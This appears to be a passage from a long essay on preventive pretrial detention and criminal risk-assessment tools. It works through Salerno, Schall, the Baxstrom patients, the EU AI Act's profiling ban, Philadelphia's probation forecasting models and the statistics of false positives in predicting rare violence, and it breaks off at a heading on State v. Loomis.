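In March 1986 the federal government arrested Anthony Salerno and Vincent Cafaro on 29 counts, including fraud, extortion, illegal gambling and conspiracy to murder. Prosecutors asked the court to hold both men until trial. Relying largely on wiretapped conversations, they described Salerno as the boss of the Genovese crime family and Cafaro as one of its captains. They offered two witnesses who would testify that Salerno had taken part in murder conspiracies. Salerno challenged the witnesses' credibility, called character witnesses and produced a doctor's letter about a serious illness. Cafaro presented no evidence and dismissed the recordings as "tough talk". The judge detained both men, reasoning that a crime family's businesses need constant attention and that its leaders would therefore keep running them.

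The Act covers only some defendants, mainly those charged with violent crimes, serious drug offences or crimes punishable by death or life imprisonment. At a hearing, the government must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that no conditions of release would reasonably assure other people's safety. This standard is stricter than a preponderance of the evidence but less strict than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Defendants may have a lawyer, testify, call witnesses and cross-examine the government's. A judge who orders detention must give written reasons, and the defendant can appeal immediately.

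An appeals court struck down this part of the Act. It reasoned that criminal law holds people accountable for what they have done, not for what others expect them to do. The Supreme Court reversed the decision, six to three.

### Regulation instead of punishment

Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for the majority, accepted that the government may not punish people before trial. He said detention under the Act would be punishment if Congress had meant it to punish, or if it was excessive for its actual purpose. Congress had wanted to prevent crimes by people on release. Rehnquist found the means proportionate because the Act covered only serious charges, another law limited the time before trial, and jails had to keep detainees apart from convicts as far as practicable. He concluded that the detention was regulation. He added that the state could already confine some people without convicting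 them, including enemy aliens in wartime, dangerous people with mental illness and defendants likely to flee.

This classification counts against the second premise. If detention is not punishment, a judge who orders it makes no finding of guilt, so a mistaken order is not a mistaken conviction. But Rehnquist, writing for the majority, still defended the hearing by saying that Congress had designed its procedures "to further the accuracy" of the judge's prediction. A defendant can therefore demand an accurate prediction without showing that it amounts to an accusation.

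*Salerno* is also a narrower decision than is often assumed. The two men challenged the Act as a whole, so they had to show that no court could apply it validly. The majority set no minimum level of risk and did not consider risk scores. It approved detention where the government proves "an identified and articulable threat", and the evidence against Salerno concerned his own dealings. A judge who detains someone mainly because of points for age and earlier arrests relies on a different kind of evidence.

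### Marshall and Stevens in dissent

Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan, thought the majority had made it far too easy to call something regulation. Suppose Congress found that unemployed people commit much of the country's violent crime, and that much of it happens at night, and so imposed a dusk-to-dawn curfew on everyone without a job. Marshall argued that the majority would have to accept the curfew because it would have a legitimate purpose and no punitive intent. The majority could reply that a curfew on millions of harmless people would be excessive, but then the number of false positives would again matter to whether the law is constitutional.

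Marshall's stronger argument concerned the presumption of innocence. If a jury acquits a defendant whom a judge has found dangerous, the government must release the defendant, even if the judge still thinks they are dangerous. Yet the defendant is equally innocent in law before the trial, and the only difference is a charge that nobody has proved. Marshall concluded that the majority had treated the indictment as evidence that the defendant would soon be guilty of something else.

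Justice Stevens, who dissented separately, was willing to let the government briefly detain someone virtually certain to kill. But he argued that evidence strong enough to justify the detention would justify it whether or not the person had been charged.

Marshall also noted that, before the Court heard the case, Salerno had received a 100-year sentence in another trial and Cafaro had agreed to work undercover for the government. The government then consented to Cafaro's release on a $1 million bond, although it had told the trial court that no conditions of release would keep the public safe. Cafaro's cooperation may have made him less dangerous.

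### Schall v. Martin and the prediction of rare crimes

In *Salerno*, Rehnquist relied on an opinion he had written three years earlier in *Schall v. Martin* (1984). Gregory Martin was 14 when New York police arrested him late one night. He and two others had allegedly hit a youth on the head with a loaded gun and stolen his jacket and sneakers. Martin also lied to the police about where he lived. State law let a judge hold an accused juvenile if there was a "serious risk" of another crime before the next court date. Martin spent 15 days in detention.

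The trial court agreed with Martin's lawyers that it was virtually impossible to predict future crime with any accuracy. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that "from a legal point of view" there was "nothing inherently unattainable" about such a prediction. Rehnquist argued mainly that many legal decisions already depend on such predictions and that the Court had accepted them before. But the courts' acceptance of these predictions isn't evidence that they are accurate.

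A prediction's accuracy depends heavily on how common the predicted event is. Von Hirsch (1972), in *Prediction of Criminal Conduct and Preventive Confinement of Convicted Persons*, used Albert Rosen's model for predicting suicide to explain the difficulty. Rosen imagined 12,000 psychiatric patients, of whom 40 would take their own lives, and a test whose cutoff the hospital could raise or lower.

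| Share of the other patients correctly cleared | Suicidal patients flagged, of 40 | Other patients flagged | Wrong flags for each correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 30 | 2,990 | 100 |
| 90% | 24 | 1,196 | 50 |
| 99.5% | 1 | 60 | 60 |

The test is informative. At the middle cutoff, a suicidal patient is six times as likely to be flagged as another patient (a likelihood ratio of 6). But there are 299 other patients for every suicidal one, so most flags are still wrong. A higher cutoff misses nearly all the suicides and does not improve the proportion of correct flags.

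Violent crime is more common than the suicides in Rosen's model, but predicting it raises the same problem. Von Hirsch cites a study by Wenk and Robison of young offenders in California, 2.4 percent of whom returned to custody for a violent offence within 15 months of release. A psychologist estimated that an index built from their records could identify about half of those who returned for violence, with eight false positives for each correct prediction. Even in the riskiest subgroup the researchers found, only 6.2 percent returned for violence.

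Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, applies this reasoning to current pretrial tools. Between 2 and 5 percent of released defendants are typically rearrested for a violent felony before trial. At 3 percent, a high-risk flag would need a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time, because there are 97 other defendants for every 3 who are rearrested for violence. Pollanen estimates that current tools have likelihood ratios between 2 and 6. Even at 6, only about 16 percent of the flags would be correct. Rescaling the scores to match observed rates would not help, because it leaves defendants in the same order and so separates violent from harmless people no better.

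Rearrest for any offence is much more common, and tools predict it better. The Court was therefore right that prediction is possible, but tools are worst at predicting the crimes that most justify detention.

These figures also show that "clear and convincing evidence" is ambiguous. A judge could have excellent evidence that a defendant has an 8 percent chance of being arrested for a violent crime, but very poor evidence that the defendant will be violent. The Act allows detention when no conditions would "reasonably assure" safety, but it does not define what chance of harm is too high. Setting that threshold requires weighing needless detention against crimes that detention would have prevented.

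### Why a harmless person does not refute a score

If a prosecutor charges a man with robbing a shop on Tuesday and he was at home all day, the accusation is false when it is made, even if nobody ever finds out. A forecast that someone has a 60 percent chance of rearrest is different because, as Flores and colleagues' view of COMPAS implies, it can be correct even if that person is never rearrested. If police rearrested all 100 people who received that forecast, there would be no false positives, but the forecast would still have been badly wrong.

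Citron's 40 percent is an error rate only if the COMPAS label means that each person labelled higher risk will be rearrested. If the label means that people with it have a 61 percent chance of rearrest, or 52 percent after Barenstein's correction, it was accurate for the group. Citron's remaining complaint is that such a chance may be too low to justify taking away someone's liberty.

Some scoring errors are much closer to false accusations. If staff enter another person's conviction, the score depends on a false claim about the defendant's past. A tool can also overstate the risk for a whole group, assigning a 60 percent risk when the actual rate is 40 percent.

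A risk label can mislead even when the probability behind it is right, so the phrase "falsely accused" fits such labels better than it fits the probabilities. Mayson's *Dangerous Defendants* (2018) gives examples. Defendants in the top category of a federal pretrial tool had a 10 percent chance of any new arrest before trial. Florida's high-risk defendants had a 16 percent chance within six months. In Kentucky, people whom the PSA flagged for violence had about an 8 percent chance of a violent arrest within six months. A judge who reads "high risk of violence" might not guess that about 92 in 100 such people will have no violent arrest in that time.

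### A label that leads to a cell

The second premise is more convincing as a claim about how a label affects a person. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter from a book on fairness and machine learning, describes a defendant who fully intends to come to court. A tool classes him as likely to miss his date because people like him have missed theirs. He can feel wronged without disputing the calculation, because he may lose his liberty over what others did.

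Defendants also have fewer ways to defend themselves against a prediction than against an accusation of a past crime. A person accused of robbery can prove that they were elsewhere or that a witness lied. As von Hirsch points out, nobody can have an alibi for an offence that has not happened yet. Defendants can check the facts behind a risk score, but those facts may all be true even if the prediction is wrong.

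von Hirsch accepts the comparison with false accusation almost completely. Suppose a man has served the full sentence for a robbery. We would not let the state keep him in prison for a past murder he did not commit, so why should we let it keep him there to prevent a future murder he would never commit? He loses the same years either way, and von Hirsch expects the stigma to be much the same. Calling the confinement regulation makes no difference to this argument. The state's reason for holding the man is that he would harm others, and if he would not, the reason disappears.

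Mistaken detention can be a serious harm without being a wrongful accusation. Suppose health officials quarantine a traveller who turns out not to be infected. If they had good evidence of exposure, the quarantine was justified, and they didn't accuse the traveller of anything. In *Schall*, the Court took a similar view of detention, holding that a judge's decision should be assessed on the information available when it was made.

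But quarantine concerns infection, which a test can often confirm or rule out, while a forecast of crime concerns what someone will choose to do. In *Law and the Crystal Ball* (1979), the law professor Barbara Underwood argued that decisions based on predicted behaviour threaten people's autonomy by treating them as predictable objects. The objection applies to a judge's intuition as well as to a statistical formula. Underwood thought that using factors people can control showed more respect for their autonomy. By that standard, adding points to a risk score for missed court dates is easier to defend than adding them for youth, although youth may predict rearrest just as well.

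von Hirsch likewise thought that perfecting the predictions would not be enough. He imagined a method that wrongly confined harmless people no more often than courts convict innocent ones, and still rejected it. Criminal law lets people stay out of prison by obeying it, whereas preventive confinement takes away that choice before they have made it. He also feared that officials could adjust the data or the formula to target unpopular groups, in ways that courts would struggle to detect.

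These objections are strongest against the practice von Hirsch was discussing, indefinite confinement after a completed sentence. Pretrial detention is usually much shorter, but the people detained have not been convicted of the charge. If his objections apply to pretrial detention at all, a more accurate risk score would reduce the wrong without removing it.

### The same risk without a charge

Mayson tests the special treatment of defendants with a thought experiment. A state installs a risk assessment tool at the office where people renew their driving licences. The tool uses mainly criminal records to identify visitors with at least a 16 percent chance of arrest in the next six months, and the state briefly detains them. Most people would find this outrageous, but Florida's tool rated the same 16 percent risk as high when it assessed defendants.

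Mayson proposes a parity principle, under which the state has no more power to detain a defendant for general dangerousness than to detain anyone else who poses the same risk. A charge may be evidence of dangerousness, but it cannot justify treating the defendant differently, because Mayson compares people whose risk is equal after all the evidence, including the charge, has been counted. The principle does not cover detention to stop a defendant from fleeing or threatening witnesses, since those risks arise from the prosecution itself.

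One practical reply is that a defendant is already before a judge, and another is that the trial sets an end to the detention. Mayson considers justifications of this kind and finds them incomplete at best. They show that detaining defendants may be easier or less burdensome, but not that a defendant's liberty is worth so much less than a driver's.

*Preventative Pretrial Detention and the Failure of Interest-Balancing Approaches to Due Process* argues instead that the charge can matter if enough evidence supports it. On this view, no government interest would justify preventive detention without significant proof of past wrongdoing or of an inability to control one's behaviour. This would protect the licence applicants and some defendants, but it would give a defendant facing strong evidence less protection than Mayson's principle does.

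The parity principle permits some preventive detention, because American law allows states to confine some people for dangerousness without a criminal charge, for example through civil commitment. Drawing on current law, Mayson suggests that the minimum for detention should be a substantial risk of serious violent crime within six months. Many people whom current tools classify as high risk would fall below that threshold.

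Her argument also gives the second premise some support. A risk score does not accuse anyone of a crime, but a judge can detain a person with a 16 percent risk only because a prosecutor has accused them of one. If that accusation is false, the person loses their liberty partly because of it, even when the score is well calibrated.

### Errors that detention hides

A judge may learn from a newspaper that someone they released was dangerous, but will never learn that someone they detained was harmless. Von Hirsch argued that preventive detention therefore appears to produce evidence only of mistaken releases. Each crime by a released person becomes a reason to detain more people, and nothing visible happens that would justify detaining fewer. Officials also know that a mistaken release can damage their careers in a way that a needless detention cannot.

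Time in custody also makes the next prediction harder. Someone who has been locked up for a year has had little opportunity to commit a robbery or to show that they would not, and good behaviour in jail is weak evidence about behaviour outside.

Risk scores have the same problem. ProPublica could count 1,282 false positives in Broward County only because a higher-risk label did not keep people in jail for the whole two years. If the county had detained everyone with that label, ProPublica would have had no false positives to count, even though just as many harmless people would have received the label.

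The obvious test is to release some detainees at random and see what they do. Von Hirsch doubted that this would work for violent crime, which is so rare that a court would have to release many people to learn much. Suppose a county released 100 detainees and police arrested 8 of them for violence. The true rate for such detainees could plausibly be from about 4 to 15 percent. Random release would also be hard to justify to the people still in jail and to anyone harmed by those released.

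In *Schall*, the appeals court tried to identify needless detention by looking at what happened afterwards. It found that most of the juveniles whom judges held as serious risks went free soon after, either because their cases collapsed or because a judge released them at the end. Martin went home on probation. The Supreme Court replied that a case may collapse because a witness fails to appear, and that probation can confirm a need for supervision. Both points are fair, so an early release does not prove that the detention was unnecessary.

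### The Baxstrom patients

A 1966 Supreme Court ruling forced New York to carry out something close to the missing experiment. Johnnie Baxstrom was serving a prison sentence for assault when a prison doctor certified him as insane. The state moved him to a secure hospital run by its prison department and kept him there after his sentence ended in 1961. In *Baxstrom v. Herold*, the Court held that this denied him equal protection of the laws. New York gave other people facing civil commitment a jury review and a judicial hearing on whether they were dangerous enough for such a hospital, but it had given him neither.

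The state then transferred 967 similarly placed patients to ordinary psychiatric hospitals. Many had a reputation as the most dangerous patients in New York. The sociologists Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed them and reported the results in *Careers of the Criminally Insane* (1974). Over four years, about 20 percent assaulted someone, in hospital or outside it. Fewer than 3 percent went back to a secure hospital. A separate follow-up tracked 121 patients for an average of two and a half years after they left hospital altogether. Courts convicted nine of them of a crime, and only one of those crimes was violent.

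Cocozza and Steadman also looked for features that would have identified the dangerous patients in advance. Of 98 patients who returned to the community, 14 behaved dangerously. Their best rule was to pick patients under 50 with more serious criminal records. It selected 36 people, including 11 of the 14. Even though they chose the rule with hindsight, it was wrong about 25 of the 36, a false discovery rate of 69 percent.

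If keeping a patient in a secure hospital counts as a prediction of assault, the prediction was wrong about four times in five. That is strong evidence that the state was confining many people in harsher conditions than it needed to, but weaker evidence of how they would have behaved if released directly, because most went first to other hospitals, where staff could supervise and medicate them. Their average age was about 47, and many had spent well over a decade in institutions, so some had probably become less dangerous since the state first confined them. Officials had also rarely made a new prediction about each patient, and some assaults will have gone unrecorded.

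The study is useful because the Court's ruling moved almost everyone in the group, including people whom officials would never have chosen to move. Bail reforms that release defendants by rule can reveal hidden errors in the same way. But the study cannot provide an error rate for COMPAS or the PSA, which assess mostly younger people by other methods.

### The European ban on crime prediction by profiling

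Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has banned the marketing and use of AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a criminal offence using only profiling or the person's personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their behaviour. The Act's preamble gives nationality, place of residence, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of characteristics.

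The ban exempts AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Police may therefore use software to help analyse the evidence against a suspect. The preamble also excludes tools that do not profile individuals, such as those used to find suspicious company transactions or predict where smugglers have hidden drugs.

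The word "solely" matters because the Act permits law enforcement tools that predict offending or reoffending on a broader basis. It classes these tools as high risk and sets requirements for data quality, accuracy and human oversight. A tool like COMPAS might be permitted if officials combined it with other evidence about the person. A points formula as simple as the PSA might not count as an AI system under the Act.

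The preamble bases the ban on the presumption of innocence and states that people should always be judged on their "actual behaviour". This is close to Marshall's argument in *Salerno*, although the European rule restricts a method of prediction and leaves preventive detention to other laws. The ban has no exception for accurate systems, so selling profiles for this purpose would be illegal even if a company could show that they were right 99 times in 100.

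## Philadelphia: weighing false positives against missed crimes

The third premise of the accuracy argument is that labelling a harmless person high risk is worse than missing a future crime. Officials in Philadelphia, who had to put a number on that comparison, judged the opposite. In 2005 the city's Adult Probation and Parole Department, which supervises convicted people living in the community, asked criminologists at the University of Pennsylvania to forecast which of those people would commit murder. Its administrators told the researchers that missing a future murderer was about ten times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. But they wanted to use the forecasts to decide how closely to supervise people, not whom to jail, so they expected a wrong flag mainly to waste staff time.

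### Forecasting murder among people on probation

Philadelphia's probation and parole department supervised about 50,000 people. Most reported once a month to an officer who typically supervised 150 to 200 people. The department planned a special unit for the most dangerous. To help identify them, *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (Berk, Sherman and colleagues, 2009) used the records of more than 66,000 cases that began between January 2002 and June 2004. It forecast whether a person would be charged with homicide or attempted homicide within two years. Attempts were included because luck and medical care largely determine whether a shooting victim dies. The predictors were facts that staff already had at intake, including age, sex, race, criminal record and neighbourhood.

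The researchers built their model on 30,000 cases and tested it on the rest. Of those 30,000 people, 322, or about 1.1 percent, later faced such a charge, so a forecast of "no homicide" for everyone would have been 99 percent accurate but useless. Logistic regression did hardly better. It flagged two people, one of them correctly, and missed the other 321.

They turned instead to a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many simple decision trees:

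1. Draw a random sample of past cases, returning each case after drawing it, so that some cases appear several times and others not at all.
2. Pick a few predictors at random and find the yes-or-no question, such as whether the person is under 23, that best separates those later charged from everyone else.
3. Split each resulting group in the same way, with a new random choice of predictors, until further questions no longer help.
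4. Give each final group the label that fits most of its cases.
5. Grow hundreds of these trees, run each new person through all of them, and use the label that gets the most votes.

Berk and colleagues built the cost ratio into the first step by drawing extra cases from the small group later charged with homicide, which made a homicide label more likely. Suppose a tree's final group contains 5 people who were later charged and 45 who were not. By simple majority, the tree labels the group harmless. If each of the 5 counts ten times, they outweigh the others by 50 to 45, and the tree labels everyone in the group a future murderer. The researchers adjusted the sampling by trial and error until the forecasts produced roughly ten false positives for every false negative.

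These are the results for the test cases:

| | Forecast: no homicide | Forecast: homicide |
|---|---|---|
| Not charged | 30,652 | 2,193 |
| Charged with homicide or an attempt | 198 | 147 |

The forecasts identified 43 percent of the people later charged, but 94 percent of the flags were wrong. Berk and colleagues reported an eightfold improvement on treating everyone as equally dangerous, with about 12 false positives for each correct flag. The eightfold and 12-to-1 figures come from the 30,000 cases used to build the model. In the test cases, there were 15 false positives for each correct flag, and a flagged person was about six times as likely as the average person to face a charge.

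*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) defines a cost ratio, such as the ten-to-one ratio used here, as the number of one kind of error divided by the number of the other, which is different from how bad each error is. If missing a murderer is as bad as ten wrong flags, the 147 correct flags justified at most 1,470 wrong ones, but the model produced 2,193. By the administrators' own weights, it would have been better to flag nobody. The flags were justified only if missing a murderer was at least as bad as 15 wrong flags, or if the wrongly flagged people were worth supervising closely anyway. The administrators thought they might be, since many were likely to commit other serious crimes.

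### From ten to one to 2.6 to one

The murder model was never used on incoming cases. *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012) describes the three later versions that the department used, starting in March 2009. They sorted people into low, moderate and high risk. High risk meant a forecast of at least one serious offence (murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime) within two years.

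The department's leaders again asked for a ratio of ten false positives to one false negative. The resulting model put far more people in the high-risk group than officers could supervise, because the department could handle only about 15 percent of its cases at that level. After several attempts, the researchers and the department settled on a ratio that kept the group small enough. In the third version, installed in November 2011, the ratio was about 2.6 to one. Nothing in Barnes and Hyatt's account suggests that the leaders had come to think missed crimes were less serious.

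Of 119,935 cases in the data used to build that version, the model flagged 18,812 as high risk, correctly in 7,112 cases and wrongly in 11,700. It missed 4,468 serious offenders. So 38 percent of its flags were correct, compared with 6 percent for the murder model, because serious offences of all kinds were about nine times as common as murder charges. The new model was no better at telling people apart, with a likelihood ratio of 5.7 against 6.4 for the murder model.

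The third version did worse on cases from 2001, which the researchers had not used to build it. It identified 35 percent of the people who committed serious offences, down from 61 percent. Barnes and Hyatt suggest that the older cases may have been somewhat different. Another likely reason is that the construction data contained 119,988 cases but only 71,976 people. A tree could be built on one of a person's cases and then tested on another, which would make the model look more accurate than it was.

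### When a flag leads to detention

In Philadelphia, officers in the special unit had fewer than 20 cases each, and the people they supervised could get therapy and help with health, reading and job skills. A wrong flag could still do harm, since people on probation can go to prison for missing an appointment, and closer supervision gives them more appointments to miss. But that harm was far smaller than the harm of a needless stay in jail. Berk and colleagues acknowledged that many people would consider the false positives far too numerous to justify punishment or extra restraint. They also reported that Philadelphia judges had asked for the homicide forecasts to help them decide on bail. A ratio chosen for supervision would be badly wrong for bail decisions, because the administrators had never been asked to weigh the harm of jailing someone.

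Berk later studied arraignment, the hearing at which a magistrate reads the charges and decides whether to release the person. Berk, Sorenson and Barnes (2016) examined more than 28,000 domestic violence cases in *Machine Learning Risk Assessment at Preliminary Arraignments for Domestic Violence*. They again gave more weight to missed crimes, because many of those concerned think it far worse to release someone who commits a brutal assault than to detain a harmless person. About 20 percent of the people released were arrested for domestic violence within two years. The researchers estimated that this rate could fall to as little as 10 percent if magistrates used the forecasts to decide whom to release, which might avert more than a thousand arrests a year.

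The researchers' summary of the study gives no matching figure for the harmless people whom magistrates would detain. Judging the policy requires that number, because magistrates could avert all of these arrests by releasing nobody. The researchers warned that jail can be destructive for detainees and their families, and they left open what to do with people forecast as high risk. The jurisdiction was considering programmes outside jail.

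The weighting also depends on what the tool predicts. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) treats missing a violent offender as eight times as bad as a false positive. For missed court dates, *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) treats a false positive as twice as bad as a false negative, partly because the total cost of false positives could be very high.

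Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021), in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Optimal Transport*, point out that if nobody chooses a ratio of false positives to false negatives, the algorithm will still apply one, which may be far from what anyone wants. It may even differ by race. In an example with 20,000 people at arraignment, Berk, Heidari and colleagues tuned separate models so that forecasts of no violent arrest were about equally accurate for black and white defendants. The model for black defendants then made 4.2 false positives for each false negative, while the model for white defendants made 3.1 false negatives for each false positive. This gave a missed crime more weight when the defendant was black, though nobody had decided that it should have more.

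Berk, Heidari and colleagues conclude that "stakeholders" and the political process should settle these trade-offs, not statisticians. That is right, but it matters which stakeholders take part. In Philadelphia, the department's leaders chose the ratio, and the people who would be wrongly flagged had no say. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) explains that officials may lean towards intervening too much because each false positive does a smaller harm to one person, while a missed crime can do a large harm that the whole community feels. The Office of Justice Programs expected most places that build such a tool to give missed crimes more weight, as Philadelphia did.

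### The threshold for detention

The calculation that turned Blackstone's ratio into a threshold for conviction also works for detention. Let p be the probability that a defendant will commit a crime if released, C_FP the cost of detaining a harmless person, and C_FN the cost of releasing someone who goes on to commit the crime. Detention is the better choice only when its expected cost, (1 − p) × C_FP, is less than the expected cost of release, p × C_FN, which gives

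p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a needless detention is ten times as bad as a missed crime, the threshold is 10/11, or 91 percent, as it was for a conviction. If a missed crime is ten times as bad, the threshold is 1/11, or 9 percent. Two judges who agree about a defendant's risk can therefore disagree about detention whenever that risk is between 9 and 91 percent, and no improvement in the forecast would settle it.

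The formula also shows that a ratio of error counts can mislead, because getting equal numbers of false positives and missed crimes is not the same as treating them as equally bad. *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (Berk and Elzarka, 2019) used data on 300,000 people at arraignment and a provisional one-to-one ratio chosen by the responsible officials, who got roughly equal numbers of the two errors. If the errors were treated as equally bad, only people with a risk above 50 percent would be detained. Yet the forecasts of a violent arrest were wrong 79 percent of the time for white defendants and 77 percent for black defendants.

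### Why the aim cannot be absolute

Citron's remark suggests that courts should above all avoid false accusations. If this means no number of prevented crimes could justify one needless detention, C_FP is infinitely larger than C_FN and the threshold is 100 percent. No forecast of human behaviour is that certain, so the court would have to release everyone. In the Philadelphia test data, the only sure way to avoid all 2,193 false positives was to flag nobody, which would have missed all 345 people who were later charged.

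Some people would accept that result. Von Hirsch came close when he rejected preventive confinement after a completed sentence, however accurate the predictions. But on this view, a more accurate risk score would be no use in detention decisions, because no achievable score would be accurate enough. This is an argument against detaining people on predictions at all, and it would make Citron's complaint about a 40 percent error rate irrelevant, since 4 percent would be unacceptable too.

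A court tool whose primary aim is to avoid needless imprisonment must either give that harm a heavy weight or set a limit on it, and the two approaches can give different answers. If Philadelphia had jailed all 2,340 people whom the murder model flagged, for two years each, and this had prevented all 147 of the offences it correctly predicted, the city would have jailed about 16 people for each murder or attempt prevented. About 15 of them would not have committed either. Someone who thinks a murder is 20 times as bad as two needless years in jail would have to approve. A rule that at least half of all detainees must be dangerous would forbid it, regardless of how serious the crime was.

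A limit is closer to how criminal trials work, where the standard of proof is no lower for murder than for lesser charges. It also protects defendants from a court that keeps finding crimes bad enough to outweigh their liberty. But any particular limit looks arbitrary in a case just beyond it.

### Rare violence and the number needed to detain

These thresholds are hard to reach for violent crime, given how rare it is and how low Pollanen estimates the likelihood ratios of current tools to be. The formula that links those two facts to the positive predictive value (PPV) takes only a few steps. Let π be the base rate, s the share of future offenders whom the tool flags, and q the share of everyone else whom it flags. Correct flags make up sπ of the population and wrong ones q(1 − π), so

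PPV = sπ / [sπ + q(1 − π)]

Dividing the top and bottom by q(1 − π) leaves only the likelihood ratio, LR = s/q, and the odds of the offence, π/(1 − π):

PPV = LR × odds / (1 + LR × odds)

Among 10,000 defendants, of whom 300 would be rearrested for violence if released, a tool with a likelihood ratio of 4 might flag 40 percent of the 300 (120 people) and 10 percent of the other 9,700 (970 people). Only 120 of the 1,090 flags, or 11 percent, are correct. Pollanen calls the inverse of this share the number needed to detain, by analogy with the number of patients a doctor must treat to help one. Here it is nine, so for each violent offence it prevented, a court would also detain eight people who would not have been rearrested for violence.

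Combining this formula with the detention threshold gives the minimum likelihood ratio at which the average flagged person is risky enough to detain, which is (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − π)/π. The table shows this ratio at a 3 percent base rate.

| How bad the errors are | Threshold for detention | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| Needless detention ten times worse | 91% | 323 |
| Needless detention twice as bad | 67% | 65 |
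| Equally bad | 50% | 32 |
| Missed crime 2.6 times worse | 28% | 12 |
| Missed crime eight times worse | 11% | 4 |
| Missed crime ten times worse | 9% | 3 |

A tool with a likelihood ratio of 4 can justify detention only if a violent offence is at least eight times as bad as a needless detention. Anyone who accepts the third premise must therefore reject detention based solely on a flag from such a tool. Machine learning seems unlikely to change this easily, since both of Philadelphia's random forests had likelihood ratios of about 6.

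The number needed to detain assumes that every flagged person is detained and every predicted offence is prevented, which requires detention to last as long as the forecast period. Pollanen uses periods of 6 to 24 months, and a shorter detention would prevent fewer offences per person. Detention could also prevent more offences than the calculation counts, because some people commit more than one violent offence and police do not make an arrest for every one. The calculation also assumes that a likelihood ratio measured in one place holds elsewhere. Pollanen's own estimate of 4.3 comes from COMPAS in Broward County, where the rate of violent rearrest in the data was 17 percent, and he applies it to places where the rate is 2 to 5 percent.

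Pollanen considers the strongest objection to be that the base rate comes only from people whom judges released, so nobody observes what the detained defendants would have done. If judges detain the most dangerous defendants, the rate among all defendants is higher, and flags would be right more often. Pollanen replies that this makes his analysis "more conservative", but it does the opposite, because a higher base rate makes the required likelihood ratio smaller than he claims. His better reply is a study that compared defendants assigned to stricter and more lenient judges, which found that releasing borderline detainees raised violent crime by only about half a percentage point. Even if the true rate were 6 percent, double the assumed one, a flag would need a likelihood ratio of 16 to be right half the time. At that rate, a court using flags with a ratio of 4 would still detain about five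 people per offence prevented.

That reply applies to borderline defendants, on whom judges disagree, but has little bearing on those whom almost every judge would detain. Pollanen answers that if those defendants are much more dangerous, judges are already finding them without the tool. This is a fair point against relying on the score, but detention may still be justified for some of them. The data cannot show how many, because no one can observe what detained defendants would have done if released.

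Pollanen recommends that courts not rely on a "high risk for violence" label to make confident detention decisions when fewer than 20 percent of such labels are correct. This is a limit of the kind described above, but a mild one, because courts could still detain four harmless people for every dangerous one.

### A day in jail or a burglary

This leaves open how bad a needless detention is, which Stevenson and Mayson tried to find out in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*. In *The High Cost of Pretrial Detention*, a University of Virginia School of Law podcast episode, Stevenson told Citron that the project began when she and Mayson asked each other whether they would rather spend time in jail or be the victim of a crime. They looked for the point at which the two seemed equally bad, then put the question to others in an online survey.

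Respondents had to imagine both being jailed and being the victim of a crime. In some questions they said how much time in jail would be as bad as a particular crime, and in others they chose between, for instance, a month in jail and a burglary. This method avoids putting a dollar value on either harm. The median respondent thought that one day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Responses were very consistent across race, gender and social class, and people who had been in jail or been victims of crime gave similar answers.

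Stevenson and Mayson count the harm of jail to everyone detained, including those who would have offended. If D is the harm of detention to the detainee and V is the harm of the crime to its victim, detention does more good than harm only when p × V is greater than D, so the threshold is D/V. (This matches the earlier formula if C_FP is D and C_FN is V − D, the harm to the victim minus the harm of the jail time avoided.) Based on the median answers, detaining someone for a month to prevent an aggravated assault does as much good as harm only if that person is certain to commit one.

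Actual risks are far lower than that. In the Broward County study by Blomberg and colleagues, defendants in the highest COMPAS risk group had a 2.5 percent chance of rearrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one such arrest. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing risk tool can identify people whose detention is justified on these terms.

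The exact answers deserve some caution because a median doesn't show how widely people disagreed, and "aggravated assault" covers injuries of very different severity. The three crimes also leave out murder, for which the case for detention is strongest. And since police do not solve every violent crime, 2.5 percent understates the true risk. But the conclusion would hold despite large errors. If the true risk were four times as high, at 10 percent, a month's detention would break even only if the crime were as bad as ten months in jail, ten times the median answer for an aggravated assault. The survey also leaves out public spending and the fear that both crime and imprisonment cause in a community. Stevenson and Mayson expect such effects on both sides and doubt that they would change the main result.

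A deeper objection is that a survey can measure how bad two harms are without showing that the state may impose one to prevent the other. Choosing which of two harms to suffer oneself is different from choosing who will suffer. Stevenson and Mayson compare their method to John Rawls's idea that fair principles are those people would choose without knowing their own place in society. Their method makes respondents impartial, but it gives the detainee no right that would hold against a large enough benefit to others. They do not claim otherwise, but take as given that current law weighs public safety against liberty and ask what follows if courts do so honestly.

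The objection Stevenson and Mayson find hardest to dismiss is the widely held view that an accused person's suffering should count for less than a victim's, because the accused is partly to blame for the danger. They answer that this conflicts with the presumption of innocence, but they admit that weighing the two equally can seem unjust when there is credible evidence that the accused threatened a particular person. Such evidence may also put the risk well above 2.5 percent. Without such evidence, to justify jailing Broward County's highest-risk group for a month on the median answers, a court would have to count a detainee's suffering at one fortieth of a victim's.

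## State v. Loomis: the right to check a score used at sentencing

Courts also use risk scores in sentencing. The leading American ruling on this is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis argued that the sentencing judge had denied him due process by considering his COMPAS scores even though he could not examine how they were calculated. The court rejected his claim but restricted how judges may use such scores.

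### The plea and the sentence

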